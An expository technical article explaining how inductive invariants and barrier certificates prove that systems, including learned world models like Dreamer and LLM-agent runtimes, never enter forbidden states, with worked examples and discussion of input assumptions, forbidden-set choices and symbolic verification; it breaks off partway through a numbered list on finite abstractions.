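# Proving with inductive invariants that a learned world model or agent state stays out of forbidden configurations

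## What an inductive invariant proves about a learned agent

An inductive invariant is a set of states that a system starts in and cannot leave. Computer scientists and control engineers use such sets to prove that a program or machine will never enter a forbidden configuration. They need to check only single steps, but the proof holds for runs of any length. The idea has long been used to study program loops. Learned agents are harder to verify because neural networks compute their internal states, predictions and actions using rules that nobody wrote by hand.

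### Transition systems and the three conditions

The proof needs an exact description of the system, usually a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of starting states, and a step relation that specifies which states can follow which. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives a textbook version for robots in which each step also includes the action that caused it. A state may have several possible successors, so the relation can represent a disturbance, a random event or a free choice of action. Whoever makes the safety claim chooses the forbidden set, the states that the system must never enter.

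A run begins in the starting set and follows the step relation. A state is reachable if some run passes through it, and the system is safe if no reachable state is forbidden. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove safety for systems with a neural-network controller, and they use the standard three conditions. Write $I$ for the starting set, $F$ for the forbidden set and $V$ for the proposed invariant. Then:

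1. Every starting state lies in $V$.
2. If a state lies in $V$, so does every state that can follow it.
3. No state in $V$ lies in $F$.

The system is in $V$ at time 0 by condition 1. If it is in $V$ at time $t$, it is also in $V$ at time $t+1$ by condition 2. It is therefore in $V$ at every time, so by condition 3 it is never in $F$. The proof doesn't require simulating a run, because condition 2 applies to states and does not depend on time.

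Condition 2 must hold at every state in $V$, including states that no run ever visits, so a set can fail the test even when the system is safe. A suitable set exists whenever the system is safe, because the reachable states themselves meet all three conditions. The hard part is describing such a set compactly enough to check it. The proof also covers only the steps that the relation contains, so it does not establish that the real system is safe if that system can make a move the relation leaves out.

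### A counter that never reaches 5

In a simple example, the states are the integers from 0 to 7, and 5 is forbidden. The system starts at 0 and adds 2 modulo 8 at each step, so 6 leads back to 0. It visits only 0, 2, 4 and 6, so it never reaches 5. Proving this with an inductive invariant requires choosing a suitable set of states.

The obvious candidate is "not 5", the set of all states except 5. It fails condition 2 because it contains 3, and 3 leads to 5. A state like 3, which is inside the candidate but has a successor outside it, is called a counterexample to induction. The candidate meets the other conditions, since it contains 0 and excludes 5, and it includes every reachable state. No run from 0 reaches 3, but the check covers every state in the candidate, whether or not it is reachable.

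The property "the counter is even" works better because it meets all three conditions. The counter starts at 0, which is even. Adding 2 keeps an even number even, and so does subtracting 8 on the wrap-around. The forbidden value, 5, is odd, so the counter never reaches it.

We can turn the failed candidate, "not 5", into the good one mechanically by repeatedly removing any state that leads to an excluded state. After we remove 3, the check fails at 1, which leads to 3. After we remove 1, it fails at 7, which leads to 1. After we remove 7, the check passes, because only 5 leads to 7, and 5 is already excluded. The remaining states are 0, 2, 4 and 6, the even numbers.

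With eight states, one could run the counter until it repeats. Without the "modulo 8", the integer grows forever, so the run never repeats and no simulation of it finishes. The same argument from evenness still works, and it is one line shorter.

Zhou and Tripakis put a neural network inside a counter of this kind. The counter starts at 0, and the network reads the current value and outputs a number. If that number is negative, the counter goes up by one, and otherwise it returns to 0. The goal is to prove that the value stays between 0 and 3. From 0, 1 or 2, both possible moves stay inside that range, so the proof only has to show that the network's output at 3 is not negative. A single evaluation of the network is enough to check this. When the state is a vector of real numbers, the corresponding condition covers infinitely many inputs, so evaluating the network one input at a time cannot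 prove it.

### The parts of a learned agent

The counter's state is an integer that anyone can read off. An agent that acts from camera images has no ready-made state and has to compute one. Many such agents contain a world model, a learned model that predicts how the agent's situation changes under its actions. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) traces the design from an early version in three pieces (a network that compresses images, a recurrent network that predicts the compressed codes, and a linear controller) to the systems PlaNet and Dreamer. The third generation of Dreamer, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, ran on more than 150 tasks with one set of hyperparameters, makes a convenient example. Researchers still build on the family, as *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*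 (2026) does. At each time $t$ the agent has these working parts:

- The recurrent memory $h_t$ is a vector that a network computes from the previous memory, the previous code and the previous action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
- The encoder turns the current observation $x_t$, together with $h_t$, into a code $z_t$.
- The dynamics predictor guesses that code from $h_t$ alone, without the observation. The guess is written $\hat z_t$.
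- The policy picks the action $a_t$ from $h_t$ and $z_t$.

The latent state is the pair $(h_t, z_t)$, because the next step depends on the memory $h_t$ as well as the code $z_t$. The latent dynamics map a latent state and an action to the next latent state by updating the memory and then applying the predictor. A decoder reconstructs observations from the latent state, mainly so that they can be compared with the real images during training. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses the same structure of memory, encoder, latent dynamics and decoder for world models in general, so little of this is specific to Dreamer.

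Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into the outputs of both Dreamer's encoder and its predictor to keep training stable, so every code has some chance of appearing at every step. If the step relation admits every outcome with non-zero probability, no inductive invariant can exclude any particular code. A useful claim about such an agent has to concern the memory vector, a version of the agent that always takes the most likely code, or a probability.

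### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a delivery robot must never drive onto a staircase, and its engineers have marked a region of latent states that stand for "on the stairs". A proof that the robot "never enters the forbidden region" could mean any of three things.

An inductive invariant could prove a claim about the world model's imagined rollouts. Oh reserves "rollout" for sequences that a world model generates and "trajectory" for sequences from the real environment, a distinction worth keeping. In a rollout, the predictor supplies each new code, and no observation comes in after the start. The transition system consists of the memory update, the predictor and the policy, all networks whose weights are available, so the only other thing a proof needs is a set of starting latent states.

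An inductive invariant may be a claim about the internal state of the running agent. In that case, the encoder computes each code from camera images. The step relation must allow every observation that might arrive, so the proof needs an input assumption that states the range of observations, actions and disturbances for which it holds.

The claim could instead be about the physical robot and stairs. The states are then positions and velocities along with the agent's memory, and the step relation has to include the robot's motion and how the scene produces an image.

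A proof of the rollout claim does not establish the claim about the running agent. Training brings the predictor closer to the encoder, but only on recorded experience and only on average. Dreamer does not train for an exact match even there, because Hafner and colleagues switch off the loss that measures the mismatch once it falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). An unfamiliar image can lead the encoder to a code that the predictor would hardly ever generate, and an invariant built from the predictor's outputs gives no guarantee about that code. Nor does a proof about the running agent by itself establish the rollout claim, since the predictor may generate codes that no permitted observation would produce.

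A safety guarantee for the internal state can also fail to hold in the physical world, even when the latent model makes no errors. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) prove this with a constructed system in *Latent Safety Filters*. The same problem can occur with quantities other than safety. *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?* (2026) points out that a latent model can conserve its internal scalar perfectly while the true energy drifts.

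People care most about the physical claim, but the rollout claim is the easiest to state exactly because every part of it is a known function. Anyone reading a published guarantee should check which transition system it describes before reading the mathematics.

### Invariants written as functions

We can write an invariant over eight states as a list, but for states that are vectors of real numbers we need a formula. A common choice is a barrier certificate, a real-valued function $B$ with $B(x) \le 0$ for states inside the invariant set and $B(x) > 0$ for states outside it. *BarrierBench* (2025), which tests language models on finding such functions, credits the underlying safety theorem to Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004).

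Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, give the conditions for a system that moves in discrete steps, with dynamics $f$ and a neural-network policy $\pi$. For some constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

- $B(x) \le 0$ at every starting state
- $B(x) > 0$ at every forbidden state
- $B(f(x, \pi(x))) \le \lambda B(x)$ at every state that is not forbidden

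The set $V$ where $B \le 0$ is an inductive invariant. It contains the starting states and excludes the forbidden ones. If $x$ is in $V$, then $\lambda B(x)$ is zero or negative, so $B$ at the next state is too, and the next state is in $V$. Lv and colleagues describe the last condition as requiring that $B$ never increase along a run, which is exact only for $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 1/2$, $B$ may rise from $-1$ to $-1/2$ in one step, and the proof still holds.

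The counter shows what the constant does. Let $B$ be $-1$ on even numbers and $+1$ on odd ones. A step never changes parity, so $B$ stays constant along every run and the conditions hold with $\lambda = 1$. They fail with $\lambda = 1/2$, because the last condition also applies to 1, 3 and 7, which lie outside $V$ but are not forbidden, and there it requires $B$ to halve. A different function passes: keep $-1$ on the even numbers and assign 8 to the state 7, 4 to 1, 2 to 3, and 1 to 5. The invariant set is the same in both cases. The demand on states outside $V$ plays no part in the safety argument, and Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, drop it, noting that the solver they use for checking can restrict the step condition to the region that matters. (Their barrier also belongs to a wider family, based on k-induction,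 that lets the value rise for a few steps.)

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier certificate as a function that separates the unsafe states from the reachable ones. A certificate must also satisfy the step condition, which makes the separation provable without first computing the reachable states. For example, a function that is $+1$ at 5 and $-1$ everywhere else separates 5 from every reachable state of the counter, but it is not a certificate, because it is the failed candidate "not 5" in another notation.

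Lv and colleagues state their three conditions over the physical state and take the dynamics $f$ as given. The policy is the only learned part of the step, and there is no encoder or latent state. Their theorem is therefore about the physical system, provided $f$ describes the machine correctly. The same conditions apply to a latent state if the latent dynamics replace $f$, but the conclusion is then about latent states.

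### Finding an invariant, and what testing would give instead

One can train a neural network to serve as $B$, but the network carries no guarantee until someone verifies it, as *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) stresses. The usual procedure is a generate, test and repair loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, traces to work by Solar-Lezama and colleagues in 2006. In the version of Wooding and colleagues, a learner samples states, computes their successors and trains the network until the conditions hold on the samples. A verifier then searches the whole state space for a violation, using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic has a solution. If the solver finds a violating state, the learner adds it to the training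 data and trains the network again. If the solver proves that there is none, the candidate is a certificate. The loop may never produce a certificate, and stopping it without one proves neither that the system is safe nor that it is unsafe.

Testing means running the agent many times and looking for a run that enters the forbidden set. Manganaris and colleagues call the directed search for such a run falsification, and they class it among the methods with weaker guarantees, because failing to find a bad run does not prove that there is none. Finding one does prove that the agent can enter the forbidden set. A counterexample to induction is weaker evidence, since the state 3 ruled out "not 5" as an inductive invariant but gave no reason to think the counter was unsafe.

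Bounded-horizon reachability lies between the two. It computes a set that contains every state the system can be in after one step, then after two, and so on up to a fixed number $N$, and it checks each set against the forbidden one. This covers all runs, but only for $N$ steps. According to Zhou and Tripakis, most earlier work on neural-network controllers is of this kind. That may be enough for a manoeuvre that ends after ten seconds, but an agent that runs indefinitely can pass the check and still fail later. For example, if the state is an integer that starts at 0 and increases by 2 at each step, and 1,000 is forbidden, a check with a horizon of 499 steps finds no violation, but the system fails at step 500. No inductive invariant can prove this system safe, because any set that contains 0 and is closed under adding 2 also contains 1,000.

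A bounded computation sometimes yields a proof that covers any number of steps. If every successor of the last set is already in one of the sets computed so far, the union of those sets is closed under steps. In the modulo-8 counter, this happens after three steps, when the computation has collected 0, 2, 4 and 6 and the next value is 0.

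## Choosing the state, the input assumptions and the forbidden set

For a learned agent, someone has to choose the states, the steps and the forbidden set before the three conditions mean anything, and a proof can succeed even when those choices are bad. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and finds that the formal ones give strong guarantees only when the criteria, the state estimates and the assumptions about dynamics match the task.

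### The state must include everything the next step depends on

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, with the top of a staircase at cell 3. The robot walks from 0 to 1 and back, counting its visits to cell 1. On the third visit it continues to 2 and then 3. An engineer who watches only the first two rounds and uses position alone as the state will record two steps, 0 to 1 and 1 to 0. The set {0, 1} then passes all three conditions, yet the robot still reaches the stairs. The induction is valid, but the step relation lacks the move from 1 to 2, which depends on the visit count that the engineer left out of the state.

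If the state is the pair (position, count), the run is (0,0), (1,1), (0,1), (1,2), (0,2), (1,3), (2,3), (3,3). Any set that contains the first pair and is closed under steps also contains the last pair, so the false proof is no longer possible.

Dropping a variable is sound if the relation allows every step that some value of that variable would cause. The position-only relation then contains both 1 to 0 and 1 to 2, so {0, 1} correctly fails the check. But the check also fails for a safe robot that resets the count to zero after every second visit, because the position-only relation still contains the move to 2 even though this robot never leaves cells 0 and 1. Restoring the count makes the proof possible, though "position at most 1 and count at most 2" still fails because it includes the unreachable state (0,2), which leads to (1,3). The set that works allows a count of at most 1 in cell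 0 and at most 2 in cell 1.

Learned agents have many variables like this count, such as Dreamer's recurrent memory. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a general form of world model whose encoder also depends on the past, so the current image alone is an incomplete state. A model built on attention has no separate memory vector. Its next output depends on its whole context (the text or codes it currently has as input), so the context, whose length changes as the agent runs, belongs in the state.

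Language-model agents also keep notes and files outside the context. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime built at Amazon that records an agent's session in an append-only log and uses that log to compute the conversation it sends to the model. The log does not fully determine the next request, because the runtime adds notes specific to each model without storing them in the log. Reproducing a request exactly therefore also requires those notes and the version of the code that formatted them. The agent's inbox, permissions and working files are stored separately, and they can also affect what happens next.

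### What the proof assumes about inputs

A second robot starts 10 metres from a wall. At each step it reads a distance sensor, moves 1 metre forward if the reading is above 2, and otherwise stays where it is. Distance 0 is forbidden. Whether a proof exists depends on which readings the step relation allows.

Suppose the input assumption allows any sensor reading from 0 to 10, whatever the true distance to the wall. At distance 1 the sensor may then read 10, and the robot hits the wall. No inductive invariant can rule out this collision, even if the real sensor never makes such an error. The problem is much worse with cameras. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 numbers, and allowing each its full range admits static as well as every picture a camera could take.

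Suppose the proof assumes that the sensor always gives the reading a world model predicts, and the model predicts the true distance. The robot stops at 2 metres, and "distance at least 2" is an inductive invariant. But if the installed sensor reads 0.4 metres too high, the robot at distance 2 gets a reading of 2.4 and moves to 1. The proof is correct under its assumption, but it doesn't apply to the installed robot because the assumption is false there.

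A bounded disturbance lies between the two. If the reading is always within 1 metre of the truth, "distance at least 1" is an inductive invariant, because at distance 1 the reading is at most 2 and the robot stays put. With an error of 1.1 metres, the reading at distance 1 could be 2.1, and the proof fails. This assumption is the most useful of the three because the engineer can check the sensor against a specific error bound.

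Nakamura and colleagues rely on the second assumption in their latent safety filter, which replaces a robot's action at runtime when the world model predicts failure. They use only predicted transitions to compute which latent states lead to failure. In their car simulation, they start each imagined rollout from the encoding of a recorded observation and stop it after 25 steps to keep it from drifting too far from the data. They acknowledge that any assurance, even from an exact solution, is relative to what the world model and the classifier that detects failures learned from their training data.

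Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use bounded disturbances for robots with cameras. Their step relation is

$$\text{next}(s) = \{\, s + (F(s) + B\,u(h(s,\xi)) + \epsilon)\,\delta \;:\; \epsilon \in E,\ \xi \in \Xi \,\}$$

Here $s$ is the physical state, $F$ the dynamics, $h$ the camera, $u$ the controller that turns an image into an action, $B$ a matrix that applies the action, and $\delta$ the length of a step. The disturbance $\epsilon$ affects the motion, and $\xi$ represents conditions such as lighting. Every combination of $\epsilon$ and $\xi$ in the stated ranges gives a successor, so a proof has to cover every combination.

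Nobody has a formula for $h$, so researchers substitute a network that generates the image. Earlier work used generative adversarial networks, which vary the image with a random noise vector. A verifier can bound the noise with a box, but Akinwande and colleagues point out that such a box doesn't correspond to a clear range of conditions. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the noise and generates one image per state, which makes verification easier but limits the proof to that image. Akinwande and colleagues instead train a renderer that takes a few physical quantities as extra inputs, so the box describes a range of real conditions.

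The training recordings hold the conditions fixed during each run, but the step relation lets them change freely at every step. This is an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones, such as lighting that jumps between extremes ten times a second. Making the lighting a state variable that never changes would remove those outcomes, but it would add a dimension to the set that the verifier has to cover.

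On a benchmark for emergency braking with colour images, Akinwande and colleagues' procedure covered over 80% of the state space with cells of starting states that it either proved safe or found a failing run from. These results are for a bounded horizon, and Akinwande and colleagues say that the guarantee holds for the real system to the extent that the camera model is faithful.

### "No sample can" and "the probability is below p"

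In Dreamer every code can appear at every step, so the claim "no sample can lead to a forbidden code" is false. The same problem arises when an agent samples its next latent state from an ordinary Gaussian distribution, which can produce any vector. To prove this kind of claim, the engineer has to modify the agent, for example by clipping each sample to a bounded region. The proof then applies only to the modified agent, so the engineer should deploy that version.

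The other option is to prove that the probability of ever entering the forbidden set is below some $p$. Bounding the risk of each step is not enough for a long run. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of leaving the safe set, the chance of having left it after 1,000 steps is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. It is enough to find a function $B$ that is never negative, is at most $p$ on the starting states, is at least 1 on the forbidden states, and does not rise in expected value at any step outside the forbidden set. By Ville's inequality, at most a fraction $p$ of the runs can then reach the forbidden set, because otherwise the average of $B$ would exceed $p$, which the last condition rules out.

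Nakamura and colleagues' filter supports neither claim when the dynamics are random. They average the safety value over the predicted next states, where a negative value means failure. If an action leads to $+1$ with probability 0.9 and to $-1$ with probability 0.1, the average is 0.8, so the action counts as safe despite a 10% chance of failure. They mention using the worst of $N$ sampled transitions as a more cautious alternative. This is still a test rather than a proof, since 100 samples miss an outcome of probability 1% about 37% of the time.

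### Three ways to mark out the forbidden set

People describe forbidden configurations in terms of the world, such as "on the stairs" or "the bag has spilled", but a proof about latent states needs them expressed as a region of latent space.

The easiest forbidden set to check is a linear constraint on a decoded quantity. Suppose a linear decoder computes the distance to the stairs in metres as $d = 0.5 z_1 - 0.2 z_2 + 1$, and the engineers forbid $d \le 0.3$. The forbidden region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which a solver handles easily. If the decoder is a deeper network, the check has to include that network too. Either way, the theorem is about the decoded distance, which may differ from the true distance. If the decoder is never wrong by more than 0.1 metres, forbidding $d \le 0.4$ covers every true distance up to 0.3. However, that error bound has to hold at every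 state the robot can reach, and a test set cannot establish this because it samples only some of those states.

*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) starts from unsafe regions in the physical state space and verifies the system in a learned latent space. Several physical states can share a latent state, so the latent model allows each latent state to have several successors. To keep the result sound, the method also restricts which functions the autoencoder can represent.

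A second way is to forbid every latent state that the encoder maps some unsafe physical state to. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes this construction and credits it to Lutkus and colleagues (2025). The physical states that map to one latent state form its fiber, and a single unsafe state rules out the whole fiber. For example, if one closed door hides a staircase and an identical door hides a cupboard, their camera images match, so the construction forbids standing in front of either. The construction never allows an unsafe state, but it may forbid safe ones. It can also make a proof impossible, because conditions 1 and 3 contradict each other if a starting state shares a fiber with an unsafe state.

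The construction needs every unsafe state, but engineers usually have only some recorded examples. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user supply one image of a failure and forbids every latent state that is similar enough to its encoding. It sets the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples. Given $N$ pairs of latent states that people have labelled as similar failures, it sorts the negated similarity scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil$, which is the 95th for 99 pairs and $\alpha = 0.05$. A new pair of the same kind then falls within the threshold with probability at least 95%. This guarantee is for a randomly drawn failure, so some failures may lie outside the forbidden set. *AnySafe* also applies the threshold to a learned value function, which the calibration does not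 cover, and assumes that the function's errors are small.

The third option is a learned classifier. Nakamura and colleagues train a network $\ell$ on observations labelled safe or unsafe, and forbid the latent states where $\ell(z) < 0$. This lets them handle failures like spilled sweets, which are hard to describe with a formula. But an invariant proved with this forbidden set shows only that $\ell(z) \geq 0$ in every reachable latent state. If $\ell$ gives a positive score to a latent state that encodes a spilled bag, the invariant may contain that state and still pass all three checks.

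Mootz and colleagues state that the label would be trustworthy if $\phi(E(x)) \le h(x)$ at every reachable physical state $x$, where $h(x)$ measures the true safety of $x$, $E$ is the encoder and $\phi$ is the safety function on latent states. Engineers use a classifier when they have no formula for $h$, so they can rarely prove this inequality.

### World models written as program code

Many of these difficulties arise because the coordinates of latent vectors have no agreed meaning. If the world model is a program over named variables, the variables are the state, the code is the step relation, and the forbidden set is an ordinary condition such as "stock below zero". Researchers now use language models to write such programs. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that these programs compute each transition deterministically, which makes formal verification possible.

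In this literature, "verified" can mean much less than proved. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) ask a person to declare the rules and invariants, and a language model writes the transition program. They accept the program if it parses and keeps the invariants on a set of test cases, with an optional review by a second model. They say this does not show that the program matches the true dynamics. It also doesn't establish condition 2, because the test cases cover only some of the states. On three worlds with hand-written reference programs, the accepted code was exact on all 24 rollouts of 20 steps. When a weak model with 3 billion parameters wrote the code, every program passed the checks, but none was correct on every branch.

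*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows that testing a model on sampled transitions can miss errors that matter. The paper adds a tiebreak rule to a small board game, and the rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A model without the rule scored 100% on sampled transitions, but a planner using that model won only 40.4% of its games, compared with 49.5% for a planner using the true rules. If a rule comes up in a fraction $r$ of random games, a test of $N$ such games misses it with probability $(1-r)^N$, which is about 60% for this rule and 20 games. An agent that acts on observations needs both the transitions and the observations to be correct, but the paper also finds that transition tests cannot detect errors about what a player can see. In a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden information, a synthesised program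 got every transition right but only 2% of the observations.

*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces formal proofs. It explores video games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark without being given their rules, writes its hypotheses as Python rules, and translates them into Lean 4, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every proof. The state comes from a parser that can read the game's history as well as the current screen. In one game, every button rearranges coloured tiles, so the number of tiles of each colour never changes. If someone recolours the only yellow tile in a level that needs one, the colour count proves that the level has become unwinnable. The colour count is an inductive invariant, much like evenness in the counter, and the winning positions are the "forbidden" set.

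Other levels can be won, but only at a cost above the budget. For these, the system searches for a function $V$ that is at most 0 at the goal and satisfies $V(w) \le \text{cost}(w,a) + V(w')$ whenever action $a$ leads from $w$ to $w'$. Winning from the start $w_0$ then costs at least $V(w_0)$. This bound can be expressed as an inductive invariant only if the state includes the cost spent so far, $c$. The invariant is $c + V(w) \ge V(w_0)$. Each step raises $c$ by at least as much as it lowers $V$, so the inequality continues to hold.

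In all six runs on two such levels, the system produced a proof that Lean accepted. In four runs, the proven bound equalled the game's true minimum cost. In the other two, the game could be won at a lower cost than the bound allowed, so the theorem held for the learned rules but not for the game. After being told only that a lower-cost win existed, the system revised its rules and proved the correct bound in both cases.

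Pan and colleagues call the missing premise "sufficient cover", meaning that the model must be able to reproduce, step by step, every optimal winning sequence of the real game. For safety, the model must instead be able to reproduce every real run that enters the forbidden set. One cannot establish this from recorded runs that never entered the set. For one variant of the tile game, they checked the proof against the game engine, covering 52,500 transitions among 7,500 configurations, but this check requires an engine that one can enumerate.

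*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes having language models write world models in PRISM, a modelling language for probabilistic systems, so that existing model checkers could verify them. This would suit claims that a probability is below some bound p, but it is a research agenda rather than a result.

### Proving the program around an unconstrained model

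Another design makes no assumptions about the learned part. The step relation allows any network output, and the invariant concerns the ordinary program that decides what to do with that output. The proof does not depend on the network's weights, so it works for a network of any size.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. If each checks the budget on its own before either has spent anything, both payments go through and the total is $105,000. In Sterling's architecture, the agents can only propose payments. A central program called the meta-agent reads the whole state and commits a change only if the new state satisfies every invariant, so Condition 2 holds by construction. He proves that if the starting state satisfies the invariants,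 so does every reachable state of the program, for every possible sequence of model replies. He leaves outside the proof whether the invariants express the right policy and whether the recorded state matches the world.

Two other works use the same idea. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) treats the language model as an arbitrary function that returns programs, and runs a program only if it passes a type checker. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves safety by induction over the steps of a hostile language model, with a solver checking each action against fixed rules. That proof assumes that the system translates the model's intent faithfully into formal terms, since otherwise the solver checks the wrong action.

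The program around a practical agent is large, and proofs so far cover only parts of it. Eisenach and colleagues wrote their runtime in Lean and proved, for instance, that a child agent's permissions never exceed its parent's when the child is created. They also proved that a tree of agents can use no more than its root's budget, but this theorem covers one batch of loans, and they note that later loans and returns would need a further invariant. They state that they have no safety theorem for a whole session, and that they argue for the combination of the individual checks but do not prove it. *MANTRA* (2026) gives each of an agent's tools a precondition and a postcondition over explicit state variables. These would be a good starting point for an inductive proof, but *MANTRA* uses an SMT solver to check runs only up to a fixed length.

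These designs work well for budgets and file permissions because refusing an action leaves the system in its current state, which is already safe. A moving robot keeps moving when a program refuses its next command, so the program needs a fallback such as braking, a set of states from which braking is sure to work, and a reliable measurement of the robot's position and speed. These designs also cannot prove anything about the network's own memory, because if the network may output anything, it may output any memory vector.

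## Covering a state space too large to list

We can check condition 2 for the eight-state counter by going through the states one at a time. A vector of real numbers can take infinitely many values, so the nearest equivalent is to cut the range of each coordinate into intervals and check each resulting cell. Ten intervals per coordinate give $10^n$ cells for $n$ coordinates, which is 100 cells for a point on a map, a million for six coordinates, and $10^{26}$ for a robot with 26 coordinates. A computer that checked a billion cells per second would need about three billion years to check all the robot's cells.

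A finite state space can also be too large to list. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) replaced the real-valued code of the first Dreamer with 32 variables that each take one of 32 values, which gives $32^{32} = 2^{160}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$, possible codes. The agent learned its policy from 468 billion imagined latent states. Even if every one had a different code, they would cover only about 3 in every $10^{37}$ possible codes. The model's full state also includes a recurrent memory, which is a vector of real numbers and is not included in this count.

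A proof about so many states needs a short description of the set. The condition "the first variable is not 7" describes more than $10^{48}$ codes, and a solver can reason about it without listing any of them. Evenness did the same for the counter that grows forever.

### Short descriptions of large sets

Verifiers use a few standard families of sets, often called symbolic sets. If one step turns a set into a shape outside its family, the verifier encloses that shape in a member of the family, which adds states that the system cannot reach.

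A box stores a lower and an upper limit for each of $n$ coordinates, $2n$ numbers in total, but it cannot express a relation between coordinates. Suppose one car is in the first 20 metres of a road and a second car is exactly 20 metres ahead of it. The smallest box puts the first car between 0 and 20 and the second between 20 and 40. It therefore includes the case where both cars are at 20, a collision that cannot happen.

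A polyhedron is defined by a list of linear inequalities, so it can also represent the condition that the cars are 20 metres apart. It requires more computation as the inequalities and corners multiply. Even a box in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners, though only $2n$ faces, so visiting every corner soon becomes impractical. A template polyhedron limits the computation by fixing the directions of the faces in advance, so the verifier only computes how far out each face lies.

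An ellipsoid is stored as a centre and an $n \times n$ matrix, and a linear step maps it exactly to another ellipsoid. However, ellipsoids fit flat-sided sets badly. The smallest ellipsoid around a square has 1.57 times the square's area, and the smallest around a ten-dimensional cube has about 249 times the cube's volume.

A zonotope with centre $c$ and vectors $g_1, \dots, g_m$ consists of all points $c + \sum_i \alpha_i g_i$ with each $\alpha_i$ between $-1$ and 1. Linear steps are exact here too, and a box-shaped disturbance only adds more vectors. The error comes from units such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. A ReLU can turn a zonotope into a shape that isn't one, which the verifier has to enclose in a new zonotope.

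A level set contains the states where some function, such as a barrier certificate, is at most 0. It can have almost any shape, and testing whether a state belongs to it takes one evaluation of the function. The description adds no error, but proving that no step leaves the set requires a search over the whole set.

### Error that grows with every step

Suppose each step rotates a point in the plane by 45 degrees around the origin, and the starting set is the square where both coordinates lie between $-1$ and 1. After one step the square's corners lie on the axes, and the smallest box around it with sides parallel to the axes is $\sqrt 2$ times as wide as the original square. The next step rotates that whole box, including the parts no run visits, so the new box is wider by another factor of $\sqrt 2$. After eight steps the true set is the starting square again, but the computed box is 16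 times as wide.

A set closed under one step avoids this growth. The disc $x^2 + y^2 \le 2$ contains the starting square, and rotation maps the disc onto itself, so one check proves that no run reaches $x \ge 1.5$. The disc also contains points that no run reaches, but this error does not grow, because condition 2 applies the step to the disc itself rather than to the enlarged result of an earlier step.

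A box can still be closed under the dynamics if they leave enough room for the error from using boxes. If each step also shrinks distances by 30%, the box around the rotated square is $0.7 \times \sqrt 2 \approx 0.99$ times as wide as the original square. It fits inside the original, so the square is an inductive invariant.

Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, used closure of this kind to prove that neural-network controllers are safe for unlimited time. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) credits them with the first technique for this. Their procedure computes a set $X_t$ that covers the states after each step $t$ and stops when a new set adds no states to the earlier ones, as happened after three steps with the modulo-8 counter.

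Each $X_t$ is a union of template polyhedra. To find how far out a face lies, the procedure maximises the successor state's position in the direction the face points, subject to constraints that describe the network, the dynamics and the disturbances. This is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables indicate which ReLUs are active. If the dynamics are nonlinear, the procedure encloses them in a table of input and output intervals.

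Their cruise-control example shows how much the choice of template matters. The car in front drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and the network makes the car behind accelerate or brake. With boxes, the computed sets soon include a collision, for the same reason as with the two cars above. Octagons also limit sums and differences of two coordinates, so they can bound the gap between the cars and exclude the collision. But they also limit the front car's position, which increases forever, so no new set fits inside the old ones. A template that limits the gap and leaves the absolute position free gives a set that is both safe and closed.

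Bacci and colleagues verified controllers for three small problems: a bouncing ball, cruise control and a pole balanced on a cart. The networks had two hidden layers of at most 64 units each. People chose the templates by hand. The procedure may run forever, because no algorithm can determine safety for every system of this kind. The proofs concern physical states and depend on the given model of the dynamics. In 2022, Bacci and Parker's *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* again combined template polyhedra with the same kind of optimisation, this time for policies that choose actions probabilistically.

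### Turning the space into a graph

Another approach divides the space into cells but treats each cell as a single state. This is called a finite abstraction, and a safety proof with one has four steps:

1. Divide the region of interest into finitely many cells, and add one cell for everything outside it.
2. For each cell, compute a set that contains every successor of every state in the cell.
3. Draw an arrow from the cell to every cell that this set touches.
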